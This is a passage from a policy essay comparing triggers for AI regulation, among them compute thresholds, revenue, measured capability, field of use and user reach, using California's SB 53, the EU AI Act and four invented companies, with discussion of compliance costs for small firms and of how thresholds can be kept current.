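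Companies have also found ways to improve a model after its main training run that take less compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The new methods could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training. GPT-4.5 was one of the three models above California's line on Epoch AI's list, and GPT-5 was not. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute again, so the line may still cover the next generation of large models, but it's a poor guide to which model is more capable.

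A model can become more capable after release if it reasons for longer, or if the company generates many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which these methods reduce the training operations needed for an ability from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴. None of the compute thresholds the paper compares accounts for this.

Running a model many times is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for quality only roughly halved in a year, and that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning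 models generate so much more text. Both studies measure the cost of use, not of training. Roodman and Bye's figure seems more relevant to thresholds, because someone who wants a particular dangerous ability doesn't need the newest model once an older or smaller one has it.

Developers may be able to avoid a compute threshold without new techniques. They can start from someone else's model or reuse parts of several, and regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to check those figures.

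A fixed compute threshold will also cover a growing number of ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The California experts concluded that compute works best as an inexpensive first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of how much paperwork a company can afford. In July 2025, California's lawmakers added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They later raised it to $500 million. The threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the full duties by putting its model in a subsidiary. But it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory could spend billions of its investors'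 money on a model and release it before those duties apply.

The California experts advised against general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and a size rule might cover a huge manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. Spending on AI development would be a better measure. A Michigan bill would cover developers that spend over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million in total over 12 months.

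**Measured capability** indicates danger most directly. For example, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It argues that the European Commission could still impose the heavier duties, because the AI Act lets it base this decision on a model's capabilities or impact. Only one of the criteria for the decision concerns compute, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025).

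Nobody knows the result of a capability test until the model exists, which is too late for duties about how to train it. The developer also has a reason to test badly, so a regulator should make sure that outsiders repeat the test, which they can do if they have access to the model.

For most harms, Wang and colleagues prefer **field of use** as the trigger for obligations. A rule for lending can address refusals and explanations directly. It will also stay current for longer, because a wrongly refused loan does much the same damage whatever technology the bank used. But rules based on field of use won't cover a model's ability to help with a weapon, since nobody sells a product for that purpose.

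**Reach** is a good basis for scaling obligations when faults do a little harm to many people. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Counting business users could badly understate a model's effects, however. The software firm in the loan example is one business user, but 40 banks and all their applicants depend on what it does with the model.

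For open-weight models, the California experts suggest collecting figures from the companies that host them, since the developers may not have any.

### Four companies under seven triggers

The following companies are invented:

- **A large frontier developer** has revenue of $20 billion, and its newest model took 10²⁷ operations to train.
- **A video start-up** has 50 staff and revenue of $20 million. It used its investors' money to train a general-purpose video model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model can't help anyone make a weapon.
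- **A laboratory software firm** has 15 staff. It downloads a powerful open-weight model, tunes it lightly to plan biology experiments, and removes the refusals that annoyed its customers.
- **A bank** has revenue of $3 billion and uses the loan assistant to score two million applicants a year.

| Trigger | Large developer | Video start-up | Laboratory software firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
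| EU compute line | evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | the same | none | none |
| California's compute line | short transparency report, incident reports | the same | none | none |
| California's compute and revenue lines together | also publish and follow a safety framework | none | none | none |
| Revenue above $500 million alone (hypothetical) | a frontier developer's duties | none | none | a frontier developer's duties |
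| Dangerous score on a biology test (hypothetical) | stronger safeguards, if the model reaches it | none | stronger safeguards, if someone tests the tuned model | none |
| EU list of high-risk uses | none for the model alone | none | none | human oversight, monitoring, notice to applicants |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | may support a Commission decision to impose the heavier model duties | none, unless it has that many customers | none | none |

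The EU's compute threshold covers the video start-up, although the company poses little risk of catastrophe. The California experts note that models for different kinds of content need vastly different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits language models may not suit video models. The start-up can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, but doing so would take time and money.

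The laboratory software firm is high-risk, but almost none of the triggers in the table cover it. Its light tuning falls far below the EU's one-third threshold, and laboratory research isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. California counts the compute used for the original model, but only covers a company that used that much compute itself. Only a capability test would cover the firm, and only if someone ran it on the tuned model.

 

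The compute thresholds don't apply to the bank, although its decisions affect two million people a year. The EU's list of high-risk uses will cover it, but only from December 2027. A threshold based on revenue alone would give the bank a frontier developer's duties, which makes no sense for a company that trains no models.

How a law combines its triggers affects which developers and models it covers. California applies its full duties only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so the revenue test excludes some developers that meet the compute test. The EU applies its heavier duties to any model that is above its compute threshold or designated by the Commission, which allows the Commission to add models below the threshold. The EU's method is better for severe risks, because a dangerous model needs to meet only one condition to be covered.

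### What compliance costs a small firm

The best-known estimates for the EU's high-risk rules date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft. The European Commission expected a company selling a high-risk system worth about €170,000 to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, these costs come to about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission expected a deployer to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. It relied on a study that estimated how much staff time each requirement would take.

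The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used figures from the same study to estimate a cost of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. The study estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. The higher total therefore applies to a firm without such a system, and a firm that already has one, perhaps because its bank customers demand it, would pay much less.

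Both figures are forecasts, and nobody can measure the real cost until the high-risk rules start. But they show why size matters, since a quality management system costs about the same however many customers a firm has. If it costs €330,000, a software firm with 40 banks as customers has to recover €8,250 from each, while a new competitor with two has to recover €165,000 from each.

California asks much less of small developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what the video start-up would have to publish: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Someone at the company could probably write this in a day.

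### Should small firms be exempt?

One argument for exempting small companies is that if only large companies can afford to comply, a law meant to control them could protect them from new rivals. Exemptions also let a regulator with few staff concentrate on the companies whose models most people use.

The objection to scaling obligations by size is that a small firm can cause great harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". Small firms can also start from a very capable model without paying to train it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that the advantage of very large models will shrink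 as the returns on extra compute diminish. If that is right, limits on large training runs won't stop small firms from getting powerful AI.

SB 53 only partly addresses Newsom's objection. A small developer above the compute threshold has to report critical safety incidents and can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish any assessment of that risk. If the video start-up had trained a model that was excellent at designing pathogens, it would still have to publish only the same short list of facts.

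It would be better to help small firms meet safety requirements than to exempt them. A regulator could supply free templates, run the dangerous-capability tests itself, allow more time for routine paperwork and pay for part of an audit. A small firm whose model proved dangerous would still need the same safeguards as a large one. But for ordinary risks, such as a customer-service chatbot giving a wrong answer, a full exemption is often fine.

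### Keeping the scale up to date

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether companies can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. These criteria are sensible, but they favour things that are easy to count. The department can only advise, and any change has to go through the legislature, because lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation.

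The European Commission can itself change the EU's compute threshold, and its scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model below the threshold. This is quicker than passing a new law but gives elected lawmakers less control. Companies also need notice before a threshold changes, since a training run can take months.

Before changing a compute threshold, a regulator has to decide whether it should cover only the frontier or every model above a fixed level of capability. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, California would have to raise its threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ after a year to keep covering only the frontier. If it wanted to keep covering every model as capable as today's 10²⁶ models, it would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁵, assuming efficiency improves threefold a year. Under California's statute, the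 department must keep the definition at the frontier, which points towards raising the threshold. The law could then stop covering models with abilities that lawmakers now consider dangerous, even though those models would be no safer.

A definition that updates itself can also stop covering models that are still dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This saves lawmakers from constantly revising a number, but a model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models come out. A regulator could use a relative threshold to decide who needs the closest supervision and a fixed danger threshold to decide who needs safeguards.

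India's committee expects some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, but companies and regulators could argue for years about whether it has matured. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying in advance what evidence would be enough to make a measure mandatory.

For example, a law could leave outside evaluation voluntary until 1 January 2028. It would then become mandatory if fewer than 90% of developers above the compute threshold had published an outside evaluation, or if an evaluator had found a serious failure that a developer's own tests had missed. If neither happened, evaluation would stay voluntary for another two years.

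The evidence that triggers a duty should come from someone other than the companies. If a duty started after a certain number of reported incidents, companies would have a reason to report fewer. The California experts mention an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, which created a risk that hardly any would comply.

A fixed start date is cruder but leaves less to argue about. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, giving companies and auditors more than four years to prepare. Lawmakers could combine the two methods by setting a date and letting the regulator postpone the duty only if it publishes evidence that the voluntary measure is working.
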